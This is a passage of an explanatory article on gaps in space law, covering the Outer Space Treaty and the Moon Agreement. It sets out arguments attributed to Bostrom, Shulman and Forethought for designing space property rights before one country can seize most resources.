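The law also assumes that a country is responsible for every activity in space. It's unclear how it would apply to an AI with no owner, or to settlers in another galaxy whose country had disappeared long ago. The Moon Agreement of 1979 went further than the Outer Space Treaty. It called the Moon and other bodies in the solar system the common heritage of mankind, and its parties agreed to set up an international system for sharing the benefits of mining once it became feasible. Few countries joined it, and it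 doesn't apply beyond the solar system.

If these gaps remain, whoever can extract resources first may in practice keep them. Bostrom and Shulman want new agreements to supplement the treaty. They think a race to outgrow everyone else is more likely than an immediate attack, but that a country that won the race could then coerce the others with little effort. Forethought compares this to Russia, which used a temporary military advantage to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and has remained powerful largely because of that land.

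Forethought recommends designing a system of property rights for space now, before anyone can take most of it. It argues that if the law clearly prohibited any party from seizing space resources for itself alone, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. A clear rule would help them recognise a violation and agree on a response. But it would help much less against a party stronger than all of them together, or one whose growing power they couldn't see.

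The Outer Space Treaty may not bind a country for long, because any country can leave by giving a year's notice. A country that started dismantling Mercury could withdraw decades before it finished.
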